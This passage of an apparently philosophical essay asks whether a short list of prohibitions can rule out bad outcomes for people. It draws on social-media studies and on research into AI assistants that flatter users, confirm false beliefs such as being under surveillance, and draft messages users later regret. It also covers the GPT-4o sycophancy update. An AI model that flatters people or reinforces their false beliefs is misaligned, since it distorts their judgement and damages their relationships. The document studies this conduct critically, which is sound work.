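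California has come closer to regulating engagement optimization itself. AB 1709, which the governor signed in September, restricts access to infinite scroll and autoplay for people under 16, whether or not a particular child has been harmed. Meta, Google and TikTok have sued to block it, arguing that it violates their freedom of speech. Katzenberger and Mak, in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law*, quote a TikTok spokesperson who defends "curating content based on user preferences". The law treats children's preferences as a poor guide to what a company may offer them, a view most people also accept about cigarettes. It does not apply the same reasoning to adults.

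### Users with no complaint

Many people don't regret their use of social media, and regret can't show that anything is wrong with their lives. In the college experiment, 40 percent of the TikTok users and 54 percent of the Instagram users did not choose the shutdown. About half of the students who began the surveys and used one of these platforms refused to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, but the majority did not. The Facebook experiment of 2018 left out everybody who wanted 102 dollars or more to deactivate, so it shows little about how the people most attached to Facebook would feel without it.

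Some of these people might change their minds if they tried a month away. The people who quit in 2018 lowered the price they would accept to stay away, but only because someone had paid them to find out what it was like. A defender of considered preference can fairly count that experience as part of being well informed. But the price fell by only 14 percent, so there is little reason to expect most contented users to turn against the product after a break.

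In the large trials, adults who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks felt very slightly better on average. The young woman in Los Angeles may well have suffered serious harm despite that small average, and a very slight effect can still matter when it reaches hundreds of millions of people. But how ordinary users feel, and what they say after they have had a chance to stop, don't support the claim that social media has emptied their lives.

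One result of the 2018 experiment would not show up in any measure of regret. People who left Facebook felt better, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, about twice as much as their well-being rose. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake would count this against quitting, even if every quitter was glad to have quit. The researchers found the loss by quizzing people about recent events, and without the quiz the quitters would have had little reason to notice it.

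## Can a person lose something without noticing? Evidence from AI assistants

The quiz could show what people who left Facebook had lost because questions about the news have right answers. It is harder to test whether someone still judges by her own values or is being fair to her sister. A defender of considered preference can accept that people lose things without noticing, provided they would mind if they found out. That view is harder to defend if the loss damages the judgement a person would need to notice it. AI assistants are a good place to look for such losses, because people ask them for judgements they would otherwise have made alone or with friends, and the conversations leave a written record.

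### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI assistant of the American company Anthropic, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
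2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions are out of line with her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. Or it might press her, without her realizing it, into ranking jobs above wildlife when she really cares more about wildlife. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of time, and send the council a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express her view.

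The second and third parts of the definition are inside standards because they measure a person against her own values. The researchers define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and they think each person has to discover her own. An assistant that replaced a selfish man's values with kinder ones would therefore count as disempowering him, even if the change was well intended. The first part measures a person against the facts, whatever she thinks of them. The woman in the experience machine (case A) fails this part every day, although she chose the machine.

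A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions, for example, could override the patient's wishes even if she never does. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for computer code, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the grades checked were within one level of the human ratings. That is a loose test because there are only four levels. A grader that marked every conversation "mild" would fail it only where the human rating was "severe".

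In Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

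A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. In about 0.048 percent, or some 720 conversations, users took on false beliefs. After Claude answered their suspicions with words like "CONFIRMED", some came to think that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270, users acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some later wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The December sample contained no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

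Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive. They asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and mostly accepted the answers. On this account, they gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude obliged. That description is fair, but it doesn't settle whether they agreed to the result. Someone who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her presumably wants a true answer.

### Who gave a thumbs-up

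Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

| What the conversation showed | Main signs of it | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | How the user and Claude behaved | Above average |
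| The user had taken on false beliefs | The user said so, or acted on them | Above average |
| The user's value judgements were distorted | Often regret or resentment | Below average |
| The user's actions were distorted | Often regret or resentment | Below average |

People seem able to tell when they have betrayed their own values but not when they have come to believe something false, though this difference may come partly from how the cases were identified. As the middle column shows, the researchers usually recognized a distorted action or value judgement because the user regretted it, and people who regret a conversation can be expected to rate it badly. Anyone who had adopted Claude's values and was pleased with them would be missing from the last two rows. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a person can "lose themselves" in a relationship for years before realizing it, and that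 their method would miss the equivalent with an assistant.

The result about false beliefs avoids this weakness, because an observer can sometimes recognize a false belief without the believer's help. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, and as a group they rated the conversations favourably, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. This is the study's best evidence that a person can suffer a loss without recognizing it. Even so, calling it a loss may not require an outside standard. A man who breaks with his brother because he thinks the brother is spying on him cares a great deal whether it's true. If he learned that it wasn't, he would probably want his brother back.

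The ratings are also weak evidence for other reasons. Only some people rate conversations, probably when one was unusually good or bad. A thumbs-up covers the whole conversation, so a user who gave one may have been grateful for forty useful messages and indifferent to the harmful one. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker answer. The grader also had to decide from the transcript alone whether a belief was false, which is easy if a man says he is a galactic commander, but not if he says his wife is a narcissist.

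Readers also have to rely on a company's analysis of its own product. In an announcement about opening its usage data to outsiders, Anthropic concedes that analyses published by AI companies often address the companies' questions rather than those of independent researchers. It has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of usage data.

### Being told you were right

Few people come to think they are prophets. A more ordinary loss would be becoming a little less fair in a quarrel, which researchers can test by experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery.

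Researchers first gave 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The Decoder reports that the most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

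Cheng and colleagues found that the models affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The figure seems to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39 percent of cases and the models' average was 48 points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

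Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested what this does to people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum in which Reddit users had found the person at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what the person had done. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel from their past and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Participants in all three were asked how strongly they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologize or make changes.

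| Effect of the flattering reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt more in the right | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| Less willing to repair the relationship | 28% | 21% | 10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

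Even participants who were in the right could object, by their own standards, to how the flattering chatbot treated them. They had come for advice, but the chatbot had instructions to treat every user as justified, so its support was no evidence of who was at fault, and they gained confidence for no good reason. It is harder to say whether they were worse off overall. The imagined dilemmas were judged by Reddit users, who may be wrong, and nobody judged the real quarrels. Some participants may have been right not to apologize, and a woman who has spent years placating a bullying brother could be better off feeling surer of herself.

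### Replies and a missing comparison

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng calls flattery a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questions the use of Reddit users as the human baseline. Strangers on Reddit have no reason to be kind, while a friend hearing the same story might well take the poster's side. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's warning that a less flattering assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

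In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors reply that the right baseline depends on the role an AI is meant to play. People use the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider, so any single comparison with humans is imperfect. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many people think of AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether friends would agree more or less than strangers.

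Counting affirmations can't by itself show how many are too many. Suppose a man has just lost his job. If he wants an evening of sympathy, an assistant that gives it is doing what a good friend might do. If he wants to know whether to sue, the same sympathy could encourage a lawsuit that costs him his savings. What counts as flattery depends partly on what he is asking for, and he may not have decided.

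Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral chatbot, explaining that participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. They compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering assistant didn't make people blame the other party more, or consider the other side less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. These aren't the same measures as feeling in the right or wanting to apologize, but the result is a reason to treat the effect sizes in the table with caution.

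### Losses that show up only between groups

The same researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, most of them discussed a personal matter with an assistant that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no assistant. People with the affirming assistant said after each conversation that they felt understood and felt better. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did but were less satisfied with it, rating their social life 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

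A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, although they planned it in advance. Still, it is a good example of a loss that nobody could notice. Each participant knew how satisfied she was with her friends, but not how satisfied she would have been after three weeks with a neutral assistant. Only a comparison between randomly chosen groups can show that. The loss is judged by the participants' own standard, since they rated their own satisfaction. If it is real, a hedonist would have to count it and weigh it against the pleasure of the conversations.

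Better information would help less than one might hope. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels and chose one to continue with, and 54.6 percent picked the flattering one. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Both groups seem to have known roughly what they were choosing, even if they didn't know its long-term effects.

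*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The two longer warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. None of the labels reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right, or whether they wanted to make amends.

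This bears on Colburn's idea that an influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's view once she knew about it. The participants knew about the flattery, at least in general, and kept the opinions it had encouraged. But someone warned that a chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong can still think she is right this time, so this doesn't show that the opinions were their own. The researchers suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them. A proper test would tell each participant that her chatbot had been instructed to take her side, and then ask her again. The researchers told everybody this only after the last question.

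Some users notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many people discussing ChatGPT's flattery found it irritating rather than harmful, especially when opening praise delayed the answer. Praise in an opening line is easy to spot, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister may not notice that the sister's side is missing.

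### How ratings teach an assistant to flatter

Chatbots can learn to flatter because developers train them towards the answers that people prefer. The usual tool is a preference model, a program that gives each answer a score $r$ so that higher-scoring answers are the ones people tend to choose. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

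The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Suppose 55 people in 100 prefer a flattering answer to a balanced one. The flattering answer then scores higher by $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. An assistant that always gave the higher-scoring answer would turn this slight preference into flattery for everybody, including the 45 who preferred the balanced answer.

In practice, developers limit this process and use other signals besides popularity. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured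 nor strongly penalised them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

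The results of OpenAI's routine tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on those results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

The flattery in the public update was so crude that many users complained within days. It is some comfort that people's own judgement caught the problem, but users in the trial had seemed to like the same model, and a milder version might never have drawn complaints. If users who have taken on false beliefs give better ratings than average, as Sharma and colleagues found, a company that relies on ratings will have trouble telling their conversations from good ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to correct this, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release.

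### What the companies tell their assistants

Both companies publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Anthropic published its rules, a long document it calls Claude's constitution, in January 2026, after the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, cited here in the October 2025 version. OpenAI also described its aims in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. Some of these rules are based on what users would endorse, and others on a view of what is good for users.

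| Rule, in outline | Company | What it appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| People may rely on the assistant if they would endorse this on reflection | Anthropic | Considered preference |
| The assistant should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, someone people return to for real value and not from compulsion | Anthropic | Partly considered preference, partly a view of what has value |
| If the assistant wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong | Anthropic | How beliefs and wants are formed |
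| If someone leans on the assistant for emotional support, it may give it, but should care that she has other support too | Anthropic | A view of what is good for people |
| Success means that people did what they came to do, not that they spent a long time | OpenAI | The user's own aims |
| The assistant should help people, not flatter them or always agree | OpenAI | Mostly the user's purpose in asking |
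| Faced with a big personal decision, the assistant should help the user think instead of giving a verdict | OpenAI | A view about who should decide |
| The assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself | OpenAI | A view of what is good for people |

The rules on engagement stay closest to what users themselves want. Measuring ChatGPT by whether people did what they came to do would settle case D, because the man meant to stay only ten minutes. The measure is less useful for someone who opens a chatbot every evening only for company, since he gets what he came for each time.

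Anthropic's rule on reliance depends on what the person would say on reflection. That works for users who regretted sending messages Claude had written, as many social-media users regret how they spent their evenings. It gives less guidance about the man who thinks his brother is a spy. If Claude helped convince him, he now reflects from that false belief. The rule has to mean what he would say if he knew the facts, which someone would have to supply.

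OpenAI's rule about big decisions is harder to classify. In its example, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, and ChatGPT is supposed to ask questions and weigh the arguments with her, not tell her what to do. This protects her judgement from the distortion that Sharma and colleagues call the delegation of value judgements. But she asked for an answer, and she may want to hear one after thinking about it for months. The rule is based on the view that it is better to make such decisions oneself. Many people would agree, but this is a view about how to live, and the rule applies whether or not the user shares it.

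The clearest outside standards are in the rules about users' relationships with other people. Neither users nor app developers can switch off OpenAI's rule on isolation and emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution treats fostering isolation as harmful, based on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. It also describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, so Claude is meant to respect the choices of people it worries about. Some evidence supports these rules, including the three-week experiment, but they don't depend on it and would apply even to a user whose satisfaction never fell.

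Suppose a widower has talked to Claude every night for two years. He knows Claude is an AI, has considered whether he should see more of his neighbours, and has decided that he prefers Claude. He would endorse his reliance on reflection, so it passes that test. Under the same document, Claude should still care whether he has anyone else.

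## Can a short list of prohibitions rule these outcomes out without judging people's wants?

The companies that make chatbots have put some views about a good life into their rules. The short list of prohibitions was supposed to spare designers that job. An argument against it goes like this:

1. Outcomes like those in cases A to E are bad, or at least some of them are.
2. None of them breaches a prohibition on the short list.
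3. Any standard that condemns them judges people's wants from outside.
4. So the short list is not enough, and nobody can complete it without the kind of judgement its supporters hoped to avoid.

If steps 1 and 2 are true, an AI can obey every prohibition and still leave people badly off. If these outcomes also failed an inside standard, designers could fix the problem by adding that standard to the list, without needing a theory of the good life, but step 3 rules this out.

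People who think satisfied lives have lost nothing deny step 1, though for different cases. A hedonist has no objection to the machine (case A), and a preference theorist like Baber has little objection to the drug (case B). Defenders of considered preference deny step 3, because the man with the feed (case D) may condemn his own evenings, and the woman in case C might condemn her deprivation if she were better informed. But the women in cases A, B and E knew the facts and agreed, so for those cases these defenders have to deny step 1. Critics who look at how wants arise also deny step 3. They could dispute step 2 as well, since hiding an influence from someone is close to deceiving her, but that objection doesn't apply to women who ordered the influence themselves. Perfectionists and defenders of an objective list accept the whole argument.

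So the argument is unlikely to change anyone's mind. In cases C and D, people with very different theories can agree that something is wrong without an outside standard. In case E they probably need one, and people who reject outside standards will deny that the outcome is bad.

### Six rules and five cases

Suppose an AI obeys the ordinary prohibitions and one further rule. The table shows how each rule applies to the five cases.

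| Rule | A: machine | B: drug | C: deprivation | D: feed | E: contentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare list | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Gert's "do not disable" | Depends | Depends | Allows | Allows | Depends |
| No change to a person's wants without her informed consent | Allows | Allows | Allows | Depends | Allows |
| Nothing the person would reject on reflection | Allows | Allows | Probably forbids | Forbids if he regrets it | Allows |
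| Always a working way out | Forbids | Depends | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, unless reversible |
| A floor of capabilities | Forbids, unless she may waive it | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, unless she may waive it |

The bare list allows every case, as expected, since the cases were designed to get past it. Case C also raises the question of whether a rule covers only what an AI does or also what it leaves alone. The features in davidad's proposal score whole courses of events, so in principle they could register hardship that the AI did nothing to cause. But he says in a footnote that for an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, it would be judged only on the difference its own actions made. A system judged that way could leave the woman in case C as it found her. The table uses the stricter reading, on which leaving her in that situation can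 break a rule.

The rule "Do not disable" plausibly covers an addict who can't refuse her injection, because Gert counts the loss of a volitional ability as a disability. But the rule must have an exception for consent, or it would forbid a surgeon to amputate a leg, and that exception would also apply to the women in cases A, B and E, who all consented. It is also unclear what the woman in case E can no longer do. She could still go to work and call her friends, but she doesn't miss either. If losing the capacity for sadness disables her, a doctor who cures a patient's panic attacks may have disabled him too, unless we can say which feelings are worth keeping. The rule doesn't help in case C either, since the woman never had the abilities that schooling would have given her.

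A rule against changing wants without informed consent has the same weakness in the three cases where people consented. In case D, whether the rule is broken depends on what counts as a change. If every passing urge counts, a bakery breaks the rule by letting the smell of bread into the street. If only lasting changes count, the rule allows most evenings with the feed. The rule could also do harm in case C. A school would change the woman's wants in ways she can't foresee, so she can't give informed consent in any strict sense. An AI that took the rule literally might therefore hesitate to offer her lessons.

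The rule against anything a person would reject on reflection does better, because the AI can ask the man whether he is happy with how he spends his evenings, and can give the woman in case C some experience of the alternatives. It allows the other three cases, because those people thought about their choices first and never regret them.

A rule that people must have a working way out takes no view about how anyone should live, but it rules out only outcomes that people can't leave. The machine in case A breaks the rule because the woman forgets that she went in. Case C breaks it if she has no means of getting to a school or a better-paid job, and the drug breaks it if she couldn't come off it without great pain. Nozick's 1974 machine, however, lets people out every two years to decide again. The rule allows a woman to go back in each time, knowing what it is, because she has a way out and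 doesn't want it.

In case E, a way out would help even less. Suppose the treatment has an antidote, free at any pharmacy, but the woman is never unhappy enough to ask for it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of falling before humanity dies out. She thinks the takeover would still be a catastrophe. So it seems reasonable to ask how likely people are to get out, and not just whether they could. But the dictator's subjects presumably want to be rid of him and can't manage it, while the contented woman could take the antidote tomorrow and doesn't want to. Her exit works perfectly if it only has to let out anybody who wants to go. If people must also be likely to use it when they would be better off outside, somebody has to decide who would be better off.

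A floor of capabilities like Nussbaum's rules out cases A, C and E, provided that people can't waive it. It allows the feed, but the reflection rule covers that case if the man regrets his evenings. An AI with both rules would miss only the drug, a result many people might accept. So the list may need only one more clause, rather than a theory of the good life. The baseline minimum of resources that davidad proposed is a clause of this kind. It is less controversial because almost everybody wants resources, whereas the woman in case E doesn't want what a capability floor would protect.

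All these rules also need a policy on risk, a problem D'Alessandro raises about absolute prohibitions in general. Nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that refused to take any chance could do almost nothing. If it accepts acts that are at least 99 percent safe, it still needs a way to choose between two acts that both fall short, because it should choose one that kills a thousand people over one that kills everybody. A similar problem arises with milder losses. An assistant that recommends a relaxing hobby to a million people will presumably leave a few of them less ambitious, and none of the six rules sets a limit on how many is acceptable.

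### People raised to be content

The woman in case E at least chose her treatment. In a variant, everybody receives it as a newborn. They grow up healthy, well fed and content whatever happens to them, and do very little.

The ordinary prohibitions don't forbid this treatment unless we count it as an injury. These people never lose an ability they once used. At thirty, they approve of how they grew up, and they still approve after thorough reflection. The antidote remains available at the pharmacy. The consent rule does forbid the treatment, since a newborn can't consent to a change in her wants, but it also forbids lullabies, bedtime stories and most of what parents do on purpose. If we exempt upbringing, the rule allows the treatment. The capability floor is firmer here than in case E, because a baby can't waive it.

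Perhaps the rules that allow this are right. Parents already hope for contented children, and some people are born with a cheerful temperament that nobody regards as a misfortune. If a doctor could provide that temperament, many parents would ask for it, and their children might well thank them.

But a cheerful woman still grieves when her brother dies. We can learn something about her life from her good mood, because she would be in a bad mood if her life had gone badly. Suppose people with good lives say they are content nine times in ten, and people with bad lives say so three times in ten. Hearing a stranger say she is content then triples the odds that her life is good. If she would say it whatever happened, the odds don't change.

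This gives us a reason to distrust people's approval in case E and in the variant without relying on any particular list of goods. It shows only that their approval isn't evidence of whether their lives are good or bad. A preference theorist will reply that approval was never supposed to be evidence, because a good life consists of getting what you prefer. On that theory the rules have no gap. But most people trust a woman's opinion of her own life because they think she is in the best position to know, though she could be wrong. If a treatment determines her opinion in advance, they no longer have that reason to trust it.

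### Thinking a life poor and interfering with it

Many people distrust outside standards because they expect those who hold them to use force. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy. By that definition, a critic who thinks the woman in the machine has made a mistake but leaves her there is not a paternalist.

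Much of the worry about judging people's wants is about how the judge will act on that judgment. An AI that declines to steer a population into contentment doesn't interfere with anyone. If people never asked for a treatment and never get it, nobody has overridden their will. So designers could use an outside standard to limit what an AI sets out to bring about, without giving it permission to correct anybody's life.

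Requests are harder. Suppose the woman in case E asks an AI for her treatment, and it refuses because it thinks the treatment would be bad for her. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts that one of his daughters can handle money, so he leaves her share to another child to spend on her behalf. The daughter had no legal claim to the money, so he doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty, although his motive was paternalistic. A refusal by one clinic among several is like the father's will, but if the AI runs every clinic, its refusal amounts to a ban.

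An AI could also do something between refusing and obliging. In an example of John Stuart Mill's, a man is about to walk over a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go on if he does. The AI could similarly ask the woman to wait a month and talk to people who have had the treatment, then give it to her if she still wants it. For case D, the encyclopedia's category of weak paternalism fits better. A weak paternalist will interfere with a person's means but not with her ends, so he might lock the man's app after ten minutes, since ten minutes was what the man intended. (If the man had asked for the lock, it wouldn't be paternalism at all.)

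Mill made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery. He thought the law should not let them, and the encyclopedia treats this as restricting someone's freedom now to protect her autonomy later. Permanent contentment is a little like the slavery contract, because the woman will never again change her life out of dissatisfaction. But her later wishes come true, while a slave's would be disregarded. Anyone who extends Mill's exception to her is in effect setting a capability floor with one item, the ability to be dissatisfied, and has decided that it is worth keeping even for a person who would rather be without it.

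An outside standard can also be a reason for leaving people alone. If running your own life is part of what makes it go well, someone who interferes may do more harm than good even when he is right about what else would improve it. Some people think you can't improve a person's life by infringing her autonomy, and the encyclopedia compares this to the view that you can't improve it by putting her in an experience machine.

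### One person's choice and everyone's

If one woman enters the machine, the people outside can repair it, find out whether its users are missing something, and help her if she comes out. She also needs nobody's permission. An outcome that somebody arranges for the whole population lacks these safeguards and would almost certainly override some people's wants. Most of the students in the early machine surveys refused Nozick's offer. Even if only one person in a hundred objected, that would be about 80 million of the world's eight billion people.

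An AI could bring people to the same point by persuasion. Suppose everybody's assistant mentions the treatment whenever its user has had a bad day, without lying, and each person who accepts does so freely. Following each user's wishes would not prevent this if users mostly wish to feel better. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues more generally that AI systems can wear away people's agency even when they do what people intend. Designers could forbid this kind of steering without judging anyone for wanting the treatment, since the rule would concern the assistant's conduct.

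But nearly everyone might end up treated without being pushed. If 2 percent of untreated people chose the treatment each year after careful thought, and nobody ever went back, about 64 percent would have had it after 50 years and 87 percent after a century, leaving out births and deaths. If 1 percent of treated people changed their minds each year, the treated share would level off at two-thirds, and some people would return each year and could describe what it had been like. If the treatment removes the wish to return, the share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

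Each of these people made a free choice, and nobody arranged the result. A critic who thinks this world is as bad as the arranged one can't object to steering, because there was none. She could say that each choice made the next a little easier by leaving the untreated with less company, and that some of them would have preferred a world where nobody took the treatment. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok had a similar complaint. This is an inside standard, and it would justify a public vote on the treatment while enough people still minded, but it would lose its force as the number of untreated people fell.

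### What the short list was meant to protect

A defender of the short list can say that this asks too much of it. The list was only supposed to protect humanity from existential catastrophe, and davidad's design included other safeguards. A program would look for policies that the human stakeholders could agree on by their own preferences, and the stakeholders would then decide whether the AI should act on one. Another component would help people state what they wanted, partly by producing courses of events that met everything they had asked for so far but that they would strongly disapprove of. A world of permanently contented people might well be one of these. The design would also limit how far ahead the system planned, so that it wouldn't lock anything in.

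These safeguards rely on what people want before anything has happened to them. Stakeholders who saw case E coming could reject it by their own standards, and nearly everyone in Inglis's survey, described earlier, rejected a future of this kind. But if the stakeholders liked it, nothing in the design would obviously stop them.

It is also unclear whether contentment for everyone would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks the most cited definition is probably the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Permanently contented humans wouldn't be extinct, and whether they had lost their potential depends on which developments are desirable. A hedonist may think they have fulfilled it, while Yudkowsky would say they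 have lost almost all of it.

One could try to avoid this dispute by defining humanity's potential as the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, and that the dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of falling still has an excellent best case. She concludes that a loss of potential is best understood as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

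$$V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}} > \alpha\,(V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{extinct}})$$

Here $V_{\text{before}}$ is the expected value of the future without the event, $V_{\text{after}}$ is its expected value given the event, and $V_{\text{extinct}}$ is its expected value if humanity painlessly died out at once. The fraction $\alpha$ has to be large. Greaves suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

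Suppose that the future is now worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Permanent contentment for everyone is worth 150 if contentment is all that matters, and 0 if it isn't. For someone who gives the first possibility a probability of $q$, the contented future has an expected value of $150q$. With $\alpha$ at 50 percent, it is an existential catastrophe if $q$ is below one-third. With $\alpha$ at 90 percent, $q$ has to be below about 7 percent. A person who is 20 percent sure that only contentment matters would therefore call it an existential catastrophe on the looser definition but not on the stricter one. (The figures also assume that one can compare value across rival moral theories, which is itself in dispute.)

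It wouldn't matter that the contented people had noticed nothing wrong. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship's subjects keep hoping for liberation because they don't know that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. She thinks the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, whether or not anyone ever finds out.

The defender's reply therefore works only on a narrow reading of the promise. If existential safety means that people survive, a short list might secure it, and the list allows case E because it wasn't meant to secure contentment. On Bostrom's broader definition, nobody can tell whether the list secures existential safety without some view of which futures are desirable. Among the definitions Greaves surveys, only those limited to extinction avoid evaluative terms.

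As his conversation with Alfour showed, davidad has since changed his mind about much of this. ARIA, the British research agency that funded his programme, announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) because AI was advancing so quickly. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he told Vals that he expects independent minds to converge on some of the same values, including a dislike of coercion, and that ethics does not rest on human values in particular. That is a very ambitious outside standard. He also called it an "anti-goal" for recognizably human systems to keep control of the future. According to the notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks it is inevitable that humans will gradually lose power and that this needn't be bad. A designer who agreed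 with him would have less use for a list of prohibitions that doesn't define what is good.

### Acting without being sure

Designers who have no settled view of the good can still object to arranging such an outcome. Take a woman who is 80 percent sure that contentment is all that matters, and use the same figures as before. If she had to choose once and for all, she should arrange contentment for everyone, because 80 percent of 150 is 120, and the present future is worth only 100. But suppose she can wait until people know the answer. If contentment is all that matters, they can arrange it then and get the 150. If it isn't, they keep the 100. Waiting is worth

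$$0.8 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 100 = 140$$

so she should wait unless the delay costs more than 20. Waiting has this advantage because only one of the two mistakes is easy to correct. A discontented world can choose contentment later, but a permanently contented one will never want to go back.

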